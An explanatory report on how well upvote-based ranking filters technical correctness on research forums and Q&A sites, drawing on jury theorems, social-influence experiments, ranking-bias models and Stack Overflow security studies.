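# Popularity Voting as a Filter for Technical Correctness in Open Research

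## What a vote score measures, and when a majority is right

In much of physics, mathematics and AI research, people post their work before it is reviewed, including preprints (papers made public before peer review), forum essays, answers and code. Many sites rank these posts largely by score, the total of readers' upvotes minus downvotes. Question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Stack Overflow work roughly this way, as do LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. The ranking strongly affects what people read, but it is much less clear whether it also separates correct technical claims from incorrect ones.

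In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist who had left academia, posted a preprint called "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything", in which he tried to fit gravity and all the known particles into a single mathematical structure, the symmetry group E8. Major physics blogs discussed it. Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi replied with a preprint giving a mathematical argument that no theory of this form can have the properties that the observed particles require. According to *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025), the online discussion led physicists to a consensus that Lisi's paper is flawed.

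The server that hosts the two preprints has no vote button. If it had one, a filter for correctness would have to put the reply above the paper, or at least where every reader of the paper would see it. A filter for interest could reasonably put the paper first, since it was bold and easy to get excited about, while the reply required some knowledge of representation theory.

### Three kinds of claim

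Distler and Garibaldi's argument is a checkable claim, because someone with the training can go through it now, as they could with a calculation or a piece of code. Forecasts, including predictions that an experiment will replicate, are resolvable claims, because a later event will settle them. Conceptual arguments fit neither category, because no present test settles them and no agreed future event will. Many arguments about AI risk are of this kind, such as the argument that a sufficiently capable AI would seek power whatever its goals.

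For checkable and resolvable claims, a researcher can compare vote scores with ground truth, an answer established independently of the votes. Conceptual arguments have no such answer, so a good record on coding questions supports trusting votes on these arguments only by analogy.

Whether a conceptual argument is valid is a matter of fact, not taste, even when people disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes logical, empirical and normative facts that can make a group's verdict correct, and validity is a logical fact. But many conceptual arguments also rest on empirical premises, and the total evidence can leave the truth of those premises open, no matter how many people vote.

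One post often mixes the kinds. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post "Brain Efficiency" argued that the brain sits at a physical limit of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, claims that *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* calls radical. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one reader wrote that some of the energy calculations seemed wrong, but that nothing important seemed to depend on them, so arguing wasn't worth the time. Whether or not that reader was right about the physics, an error in a checkable part can leave the larger argument standing, and a voter casts a single vote on the whole post. Voting also cannot draw attention to an objection that nobody has bothered to write up.

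### What one upvote can mean

Paul, Hong and Chi (2012), in *Who Is Authoritative?*, asked ten active Quora users what they voted for. The users named answers that were well written, seemed to come from an expert, or expressed a view they shared or wanted to promote. Some votes had little to do with the answer. One participant described upvoting acquaintances as "more like a social signal", since they would see the voter's name in a notification. Another complained that people with many followers get upvotes even for answers that make no sense. The interviews show that these motives exist, but ten are too few to establish how common each one is.

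An upvote can mean that the claim is true, that the item was useful, that it was well written, that the voter agrees with its outlook, or that more people should see it. Voters could honestly have wanted more people to see Lisi's preprint even if it was wrong. They might upvote a one-line correction of a sign error only because it is true. LessWrong and the EA Forum have a separate vote for agreement with a comment. Even Arvan and colleagues, who want crowds to review papers, have them judge "quality", and they allow that a timely article may deserve a high rating despite mediocre execution.

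The score also mixes approval with turnout. If each upvote adds one point, each downvote subtracts one, and a share $x$ of $n$ voters vote up, the score is $n(2x-1)$. A post with 500 voters, 60% of them in favour, scores 100. A reply with 40 voters, 95% of them in favour, scores 36. The post ranks higher even though the reply has a much higher approval rate.

### Two ways to fail

A filter for correctness can err by ranking a false claim high or by ranking a correct refutation low. A refutation is an argument or check showing that a specific claim is false or that a specific inference does not hold. Readers of a false post lose a few minutes if a correction appears directly beneath it. If the correction is ranked too low for them to see, they leave with the false belief and no reason to doubt it.

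Buried refutations are also harder to measure than popular errors. Anyone can check a list of popular posts for ones that turned out wrong, but counting buried refutations requires searching for posts that the ranking has made hard to find.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well voting filters out unsound posts. Suppose 95 of every 100 popular technical posts are sound and voters approve all 100. The voters are right 95% of the time but catch none of the five unsound posts.

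### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. Take $n$ voters, with $n$ odd so that ties cannot occur, and a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is correct is then

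$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to be a majority.

The theorem requires competence, meaning that $p$ exceeds one half, and independence, meaning that whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is. If both conditions hold, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1.

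Adding two voters to a group can change the outcome only if the majority led by one vote. The new voters overturn a wrong majority if both are right, or a right majority if both are wrong. Under the binomial distribution, the first case is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as the second, where $p$ is each voter's probability of being right. This ratio is greater than 1 exactly when $p$ is greater than one half.

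Suppose voters judge whether a refutation is correct, with an upvote for yes and a downvote for no. With 101 voters at $p=0.6$, about 61 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51, so it will be wrong only if the number of correct votes falls about two standard deviations below average. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, put the majority's accuracy at 0.979. At $p=0.4$, the majority is right with probability 0.021. The table gives their figures for two levels of accuracy; the row for 0.40 follows from the row for 0.60 by symmetry.

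| Accuracy of each voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.247 | 0.021 | about 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.60 | 0.753 | 0.979 | about 1 |

When each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters improves the majority's accuracy slowly. According to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80% accuracy with 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time, it needs 1,771 voters, and few replies on a research forum get that many votes.

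You can't tell from the tally which row of the table applies. Goodin points out in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* that a 60:40 result in a large electorate implies an average accuracy of either 0.60 or 0.40, and that one still has to decide which. A community that already trusts its own judgement will pick 0.60.

### A refutation most voters cannot follow

List and Goodin note that a version of the Condorcet jury theorem holds even when voters differ in accuracy, as long as their average accuracy is above one half. For a hard refutation, it is unclear whether the average is that high.

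Suppose 20% of voters can follow the argument, and they judge it correctly 90% of the time. The other 80% go by surface cues: how confident the reply sounds, who wrote the original post, whether the conclusion fits what they already believe. When a refutation is correct but unwelcome, those cues point the wrong way, so say these voters are right 40% of the time. A voter drawn at random is then right with probability

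$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.18+0.32=0.5.$$

The vote is a coin toss, and it stays a coin toss with a thousand voters or a million.

About 20 of the 101 voters understood the argument, and a majority of 21 such voters would be wrong less than twice in a million votes, but counting everyone equally lost the benefit of their knowledge. Small changes in the share of voters who can follow the argument also have a large effect. If 30% can, average accuracy is 0.55 and a majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time. If only 15% can, average accuracy is 0.475 and the majority is right about 31% of the time, or roughly 6% with 1,001 voters. Votes on popular posts would therefore be especially unreliable if, as seems likely, a wider audience contains a smaller share of specialists.

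### What shared errors do to the count

Those calculations still assumed independence. Suppose instead that any two voters' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the share of correct votes is then larger than it would be for independent voters, by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$. One can ask how many independent voters would produce the same variance, and the answer is the effective number of voters:

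$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

However large the number of voters $n$ gets, the effective number of independent voters never exceeds $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between votes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

Because their votes are correlated, the 101 voters, each correct with probability 0.6, are equivalent to only about nine independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a normal approximation for converting an effective number of voters into majority accuracy. Here it gives about 0.73, compared with 0.979 if all 101 votes were independent. Even with unlimited voters, accuracy would reach only about 0.74. These figures are rough because different patterns of dependence can produce the same pairwise correlation but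 different accuracies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlated errors in a panel of nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was 72.0% accurate and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Forum readers' errors could be more or less correlated than those of language models, but the same formula applies.

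### Voters who choose to vote and can see the tally

Human voters' errors can be correlated even when the voters don't influence one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses, common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and methodology are enough, and a forum's regular readers share a great deal of all three. Votes are often independent once these common causes are held fixed, but the competence condition can then fail, because some possible common causes are misleading and make the typical voter more often wrong than right. A very large crowd therefore does about as well as its shared evidence allows.

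Forum voters influence one another, though. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability $r$ and otherwise judges alone. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability $(1-r)p$, which is above one half only if $r<1-1/(2p)$. For $p=0.6$ the limit is one sixth, so if more than one vote in six copies a prominent commenter, the majority of a large crowd will be wrong nearly every time that commenter is.

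Voting in sequence can also lead to the same result through herding, in which people follow the votes they can already see. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, studied a harsher setting, where voters with no reliable information of their own repeatedly imitate or oppose the people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. The majority was still right more often than a randomly chosen voter whenever individual voters ended up right more than half the time. But the majority could be less accurate when voters influenced each other than when they listened only to the leaders. In simulations this loss was largest in networks dominated by a few hubs, and a front page that shows everyone the same few authors seems similar to such a hub.

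Condorcet's jurors all cast a ballot, but a refutation gets votes only from people who opened the thread and cared enough to vote. If most of them liked the original post, they may well judge a sound objection to it correctly less than half the time, and adding more of them then makes the majority less likely to be right.

Arvan and colleagues address several of these worries in their case for crowd review. To counter organised voting campaigns, they suggest publishing the average score from endorsed experts next to the overall average, so that a gap between the two alerts readers. They also recommend the median score, which resists manipulation as long as fewer than half the scores are manipulated. This doesn't help with up-or-down votes, where the median is simply the majority. On snowballing opinions, they argue that some deference to early reviewers is harmless if each reviewer adds some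 insight of their own, and that academics like to disagree. They also point out that journal review is a weak alternative, since studies find that referees agree with each other very little. These are fair points, but the argument depends on how correlated open reviewers' opinions are, and they concede that they know of no empirical work on this.

Pivato (2016) argues more generally in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that, with a suitable voting rule, a large crowd can still converge on the truth despite correlation, provided the average correlation between voters becomes small as the crowd grows. That condition could hold where people are swayed mainly by a few neighbours. It is less plausible in a thread where every voter sees the same post, the same author's name and a running vote total.

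It also matters whether voters see each other's reasons or only the score. Discussion can make votes more accurate as well as more correlated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry conjectures that it usually improves individual judgement by giving people more to go on. Reading Distler and Garibaldi's argument, for example, gives someone voting on Lisi's paper a reason for their vote. If they see only that the paper stands at +300, they know how earlier voters voted but cannot tell how many of them checked the mathematics.

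## How early votes and page position change the ranking

Distler and Garibaldi's argument can only persuade people who see it. On a site that sorts by score, whether they see it depends heavily on the people who voted first. Upvotes raise an item's score and move it up the page, where more people read it and some of them vote too. The next visitor then sees the item in a higher position, with a higher score beside it.

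Position bias and herding both feed this loop. Position bias is the tendency to choose whatever comes first in a list, regardless of quality, even when the page shows no scores. Herding is the tendency to follow other people's votes, so it requires visible votes but occurs even when the page order is random. Because most sites combine the two, ordinary voting data rarely show how much each contributes.

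The ranking formulas add a bias of their own towards early votes. Reddit is a site where users post links in topical communities and vote on them. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that Reddit used to order posts within a community:

$$\log(\text{upvotes}-\text{downvotes})-\frac{\text{age in minutes}}{750}.$$

The ranking uses the logarithm of net votes, so a post gains as much from going from 1 net vote to 10 as from going from 10 to 100. A post that doesn't get its first few votes early moves down the page as it ages, so fewer and fewer people see it and can vote for it.

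Stoddard also nearly isolated the effect of position on Hacker News, a similar site for programming and technology that shows 30 articles per page. He compared articles that entered its main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. The ranking formula treated these articles almost identically, so each one's starting page depended mostly on what else was competing at that moment. Few users ever look at the second page, and articles that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, against 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

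### Eight runs of the same market

An ordinary site runs each vote only once, so nobody can see how else it might have gone. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by running the same market eight times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, who could listen to songs, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants saw nothing about what anyone else had chosen. The others each entered one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

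Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world. In the first, every participant saw the songs in a grid, in their own random order, so the download count was the only sign of what others liked. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column sorted by downloads, so both count and position showed what others liked.

In both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

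The two experiments are not fully comparable, because the layout changed from a grid to a column and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in recruitment mattered much. A bigger limitation for this report is that they measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. That is reasonable for songs, but by the same measure a false technical claim would score highly if most readers, judging independently, found it convincing.

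Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to separate the effect of position from that of visible votes. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to vote for the interesting stories in lists of science stories, and varied how the lists were ordered. According to Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, the experiment found that visible votes affected popularity about half as much as position and content did. Hiding vote counts while still sorting by them would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

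### One fake vote

For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) spent five months randomly giving 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote, according to MIT News. A fake upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average.

This site ordered comments by recency, so a fake upvote could not move a comment up the page. The increase had to come from people seeing the score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the fake votes drew more voters but, as far as the team could tell, not a more favourable type of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

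Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some users added their own downvotes, but others upvoted the comments to correct the score, and the two responses cancelled out. If forum readers behave the same way, one undeserved upvote on a bad post distorts the ranking for longer than one unfair downvote on a sound refutation.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) tested how a single vote affects the later scores of posts and comments on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program selected the newest post every two minutes and, after a delay of up to an hour, randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later the program recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. The experiment covered 93,019 posts, and a second program did the same for comments on posts that were gaining popularity.

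| Experiment | Default order on the site | Fake upvote | Fake downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | newest first | +25% | no lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | by score and age | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | by ratio of upvotes to downvotes | no significant effect on the average | −37.4% |

The two teams disagree about downvotes, and the most plausible reason is the order of comments on the page. Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default. In a long thread, one downvote may be enough to push a new comment out of view, so the people who would have corrected the vote never see it. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably the explanation, but they could not test it because they did not record each comment's position on the page. If they are right, readers repair unfair downvotes only on comments they can still see.

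The comment result needs some caution. Glenski and Weninger report a sample of 128,316 comments in their introduction but 96,486 in their methods section. The difference is exactly the 31,830 comments that received a fake downvote, so the larger figure probably counts that group twice. The three groups also range from 28,952 to 35,704 comments, which is far too wide a spread for chance if each comment was equally likely to end up in any group. Something besides the random draw must have affected which comments stayed in the data, and it could have biased the comparison.

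Averages can also mislead on a site where a few items score in the thousands and most score almost nothing. An upvoted post was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000, which explains some of the rise in the average. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper on the same posts, also reports medians. The fake upvote left the median post at a score of 2, and the fake downvote lowered it to 1. A refutation on a quiet forum is much closer to the median post than to one with 2,000 points. None of these sites is a research forum, though Gwern Branwen ran a related experiment on LessWrong using early comments instead of votes.

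### How a worse answer can stay on top

Songs and news links have no correct answer, so these experiments cannot show whether the loop keeps errors in place. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, used questions with correct answers, such as how many dots a picture contains or how much larger one shape is than another. They recruited about 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly among three groups. The first group typed in their own estimates. The second and third groups chose the better of two proposed answers, shown one above the other in random order. The second group was given no explanation of the order, while the third was told that the top answer was the more popular one.

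People chose the top answer 52% of the time without the popularity label and 59% of the time with it. The order was random, so an unbiased group would have chosen it about half the time.

Burghardt and colleagues then built a two-parameter model of the choice. With probability $r$, a person picks at random. Otherwise, with probability $p$, they take the top answer regardless of its quality. If they do neither, they compare both answers with their own guess and choose the closer one. Let $s$ be the probability that this unbiased comparison favours the better answer. When the two answers are almost equally good, $s$ is close to one half.

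If the better answer is at the bottom, the probability that a person chooses it is

$$\frac r2+(1-r)(1-p)s.$$

If it is at the top, it also gets the people who always take the top answer, and the probability rises by $(1-r)p$.

Now suppose a site puts whichever answer has more votes at the top. The better answer is only certain to get there eventually if it wins more than half of the new votes while it is still at the bottom. That requires

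$$\frac r2+(1-r)(1-p)s>\frac12.$$

Subtracting $r/2$ from both sides gives $(1-r)(1-p)s>(1-r)/2$, and dividing by $(1-r)(1-p)$ leaves

$$s>\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

The random voters drop out because they split evenly between the answers. What matters is $p$, the pull of the top position.

Without a label marking the top answer as the popular one, the best fit to the data was $p=0.05$, which means the better answer must win about 53% ($1/1.90$) of unbiased comparisons to be sure of reaching the top. With the label, the best fit was $p=0.21$, which raises this threshold to about 63% ($1/1.58$).

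With the label and the fitted value $r=0.08$, a better answer that wins 60% of them gets about 67% of new votes if it starts at the top but only about 48% if it starts at the bottom. Whichever answer leads after the early votes tends to keep its lead, and further voting entrenches it. In simulations of this process with similar parameters, Burghardt and colleagues found that when the answers were close in quality and the worse one started a few votes ahead, it usually stayed first, even after 20,000 votes.

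This makes Condorcet's theorem less reassuring. In the earlier example where 30% of voters could follow a refutation, the average voter was right 55% of the time, and enough independent voters would almost certainly have reached the right verdict. But 55% is below the 63% threshold. If those voters chose between a false claim and its refutation when the false claim was already at the top with the popularity label, the refutation would get only about 44% of their votes.

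Recovery can be slow even above the threshold. A better answer that wins 70% of unbiased comparisons gets about 55% of new votes while in the bottom position, so making up a ten-vote deficit takes around 100 new votes. Many forum comments never receive that many votes.

The exact thresholds come from an artificial task in which paid strangers chose between two options and needed no expertise. The effect of position was similar in size to one measured on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, but $p$ varied with the type of question. For the five dot-counting questions alone, the fit with the label gave a $p$ of about 0.36, which would raise the threshold to 78%. Burghardt and colleagues mostly defined the better answer as the one closer to the average guess rather than to the true value, but using the true values gave very similar results.

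### Whether the ranking recovers

However, van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that a worse option's early lead usually disappears. The option locks in only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its current share of the choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose it unprompted, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick it. If later people settle halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. Its share then starts to fall, which makes the next people less likely to choose it, so the share keeps falling.

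He reanalysed six earlier studies in which a worse option had a false lead, and found that the better option gained in every one. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people matched the lengths of lines after hearing several of the experimenter's accomplices agree on an obviously wrong answer. Only 37% went along with them, and that fell to 9% when one other person gave the right answer. This suggests that one visible correction on a forum could help a lot.

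In *Leading the Herd Astray*, the sequel to Music Lab, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed the false version to some of their 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt looked at the same data and concluded that the process had already corrected much of the error and was still doing so when the trials stopped. In his own longer experiment, the better option won every trial.

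Van de Rijt's result is good evidence that seeing other people's choices does not by itself make a mistake permanent. But his argument assumes that people can consider the unpopular option as easily as the popular one, which they can't do on a ranked page. A falling share also doesn't prove that the ranking will correct itself. In Burghardt and colleagues' model, a worse answer that starts with 95% of the votes loses share, but if the better answer wins 60% of unbiased comparisons, the worse one settles at about 52% and stays at the top. Van de Rijt also defines the better option as the one that at least half of people would choose without knowing what others chose, so his result doesn't show that a correct claim would recover if most readers would reject it.

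Stoddard's main results are the best evidence in favour of real sites. He recorded votes on Hacker News and several Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks and fitted a model of the form

$$\text{expected votes}=\exp\big(\text{position}+\text{quality}+\beta_1\,\text{age}+\beta_2\log(\text{score})\big).$$

The model attributes some of an article's votes to its position on the page, its age and its displayed score, and treats the rest as quality. Quality is in effect the score an article would get if the same number of people saw every article and none of them could see the votes. The rank correlation between estimated quality and actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News, 0.54 on Reddit's r/worldnews, and between 0.59 and 0.75 in the other Reddit communities he reports. He found few mediocre articles among the most popular ones.

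Stoddard had no independent measure of quality, so he inferred it from the votes. He checked the method on Music Lab, where it predicted fairly well which songs people would download from a randomly ordered list. The model can therefore correct for position, but not for a mistake that the voters share. A popular article with a false headline would get a high quality estimate, which would raise the correlation between score and estimated quality. Some of that correlation is also built in, because the same votes go into both.

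The data also leave out the articles most hurt by the loop. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The others drew too few votes to estimate their quality, and Stoddard thinks some of them were probably good. On Reddit, reposting partly makes up for this. He cites a study by Eric Gilbert, which found that users had posted more than half of the popular images before, without success. People have less reason to keep reposting a technical refutation, especially one about a thread that readers have already left.

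### Correcting the ranking or hiding the score

If position distorts votes in a predictable way, a site can try to undo the distortion. Burghardt and colleagues propose an algorithm, RAICR, that records an answer's position at each vote. Given values for $p$ and $r$, it finds the $s$ that best fits the votes and puts the answer with $s$ above one half first.

Suppose an answer stood at the bottom for 100 votes and won 46 of them. Ranking by votes would leave it there. With $p=0.21$ and $r=0.08$, the estimate is

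$$s=\frac{0.46-0.04}{0.92\times0.79}\approx0.58,$$

so the algorithm would move the answer to the top. With only 100 votes the standard error is about 0.07, which makes this a reasonable bet but not much more. In simulations, RAICR did at least as well as ranking by popularity and was often better after 20 to 50 votes. It usually stayed ahead when the researchers gave it the wrong parameters, although it did slightly worse in one case where the true position bias was weaker than it assumed.

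RAICR has been tested only in simulation, but Abeliuk and colleagues tried a related idea on real people. They showed ten science stories to 1,621 visitors, each of whom could open one story and recommend it. They split the visitors into 16 separate groups, four for each of four page designs. One design ordered stories by number of recommendations. Two ordered them by the share of readers who recommended them, but only one of these displayed popularity. The fourth used random order and showed no popularity information.

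When visitors could see popularity, ordering stories by the share of readers who recommended them made outcomes significantly more consistent between worlds than ordering by total recommendations. Part of that gain may come from the experiment's design. The share-based order used data from all 16 worlds, while each popularity-ranked world used only its own. The share-based order was also the same in every world at any given moment, which by itself would tend to make outcomes more alike. With about 100 visitors per world, the experiment was too small to show whether share-based ordering produced outcomes as consistent as random ordering did.

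Both methods estimate what readers would prefer if page position did not influence them. Correcting for position helps a refutation that readers accept once they see it, but not one that most of them misunderstand.

Burghardt and colleagues also mention two simpler remedies. A site could show new items in random order until they have enough votes, or it could rank them normally and hide their scores for a while. Random order sends readers to a lot of material that isn't worth their time. Hiding scores still lets readers guess what others thought from an item's position on the page.

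Some evidence for hiding scores comes from beer ratings. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) compared beers that had a high first rating on one of the two leading beer-rating sites and a low one on the other. Later ratings on each site were biased towards the first. The effect corresponded to an 18% difference in ranking position for the second rating and 10% for the fifth. The study suggests that if a site hid ratings until a beer had ten, those ten would be effectively independent.

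The case for using either remedy on a working site is still mostly inferred from experiments like these, and Burghardt and colleagues did not test their two suggestions. The nearest thing to a field comparison is a study by Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman, which Glenski and Weninger describe. Opinions followed regular patterns on a platform that hid earlier ratings until people had voted, but became either neutral or polarised on one that displayed them. However, the two platforms had different users, and the study did not check whether hiding ratings brought the better items to the top.

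### Few readers vote

All these remedies also need votes. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors, or one in 400, vote on what they view, although they note that their data don't show this directly. The first few votes on a reply might come from the author's friends or from people annoyed by the reply, and no statistical correction can recover the opinion of the hundreds who read it without voting.

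Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, is an extreme example of a site where few votes are cast. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first months, between late January and early March 2026. More than half of the posts and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. Agents cast almost no downvotes, and all the comments together received only 1,084.

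The votes that did exist were almost uncorrelated with a post's length in words (0.063) or whether it contained a link (0.018). Length and links are crude measures of quality, so these figures don't rule out that the agents recognised good arguments in some other way. Upvotes correlated most strongly with the number of comments (0.317). Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the same loop as on human sites, where early upvotes make a post more visible, which brings comments and then more upvotes.

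Agents seem to have voted rarely because of their instructions more than any inability to judge. About every 30 minutes, an agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook and followed it. The checklist included steps for reading the feed and commenting, but for a long time it had none for voting. The platform's general advice to upvote good posts had little effect until voting became an explicit step.

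## Whether votes find the right answer when it can be checked

Programming answers are easier to check than most forum posts, though they don't come with an answer key as dot-counting questions do. Anyone can run a piece of code, and for some kinds of code there are published rules about what makes it unsafe. Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site for programmers, is therefore a good place to compare votes with ground truth.

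On Stack Overflow, users vote on answers, and the person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted. Each upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points of reputation. The site shows the author's reputation and any gold, silver or bronze badges beside their name.

### Secure and insecure answers

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, compared the scores of secure and insecure answers about Java programming. They found 25,855 code snippets that seemed to use a Java security library. That was too many to read, so they read only the 8,690 that closely resembled at least one other snippet.

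They labelled a snippet insecure if it broke any rule on a list taken from earlier security research. The rules prohibited, for example, accepting any server's certificate, encrypting with the weak DES cipher, and generating RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Code that used a security library and broke no rule counted as secure. An answer with any insecure snippet counted as insecure, which left 785 secure and 644 insecure answers.

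| Average | Secure answers | Insecure answers | p-value of rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the answer | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,508 | 0.0015 |
| Reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 |

The rank test measures whether a randomly chosen insecure answer tends to outscore a randomly chosen secure one, and it found no sign of a difference in scores. The gap between the average scores in the first row therefore comes mostly from a small number of very popular insecure answers. Even the difference in views is small by this measure. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure answer, the insecure one has the more viewed thread about 55% of the time.

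The study shows that the score is almost useless for telling secure answers from insecure ones, which makes it a poor filter. It doesn't show that voters generally prefer insecure code.

Accepted answers were no safer than answers picked at random. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Reputation may help a little. The paper gives two different counts of insecure answers from "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 points (71 of 208 and 26 of 72), but both are about a third. Fischer and colleagues conclude that users cannot rely on reputation, and a one-in-three failure rate is too high for security code.

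Their sample contains only code that appeared more than once, so it may not represent rarer answers. But Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found similar results for reputation when they repeated six other security studies on newer data. In Python, users who posted insecure snippets had about the same reputation as users who posted other snippets. In C and C++, reputation had an extremely small effect on the number of weaknesses.

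Jallow and Bugiel also ran an automated detector, which flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of the others as insecure. When they checked a selection of the flagged posts by hand, only 11% were actually insecure, so this comparison is weak evidence about how acceptance relates to security. Four of the six studies gave noticeably different results on the newer data. The other two were both about Java cryptography, and Jallow and Bugiel suggest that their results stayed similar because finding and fixing such flaws takes specialists.

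Bad answers also affect the code people write. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, some of whom could use only one source of information. Those with only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those with only books or only the official documentation.

### Age, exposure and convenience

Older answers have had more time to collect votes, and some were written when their methods still seemed safe. A voter who approved such an answer then wasn't necessarily wrong, but the vote still counts today. Insecure answers in the Java sample were older, but by a negligible margin. Developers also kept recommending methods long after their weaknesses were public. In 2012, the Flame malware exploited a weakness in MD5, a function for computing digital fingerprints of data, yet the number of answers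 that used MD5 peaked in 2014.

Exposure explains more, because insecure answers were in threads with about twice as many views and so had more potential voters. Dividing the average score by the average views gives about 0.27 points per thousand views for secure answers and 0.38 for insecure ones. Insecure answers still score higher, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8. For answers about hash functions such as MD5, the order reverses, with 0.24 for secure answers and 0.19 for insecure ones. These figures are rough, since the scores are rounded and the views are for whole threads.

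Fischer and colleagues also point to convenience. The worst category was SSL/TLS, the protocols that secure web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. A typical question comes from someone whose program can't connect because it can't verify a server's certificate. The short solution is to make the program accept every certificate, which removes the error but lets an attacker who intercepts the connection pose as the server. A proper solution requires a valid certificate and more complicated code. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets accepted every certificate. Of its 32 copies, 13 were in accepted answers, and 25 had no warning in the answer or the comments.

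Many voters also probably couldn't see the flaw. Fischer and colleagues examined ten of the 40 groups of similar snippets that contained both secure and insecure code. In each of the ten, the difference came from the settings passed to the same functions. One user with a reputation of 27,700 had posted two almost identical encryption snippets, one with the setting "AES/ECB" and the other with "AES/CFB". Both run and produce scrambled text. The user didn't mention that ECB turns identical blocks of text into identical scrambled blocks, which leaves patterns in the original visible.

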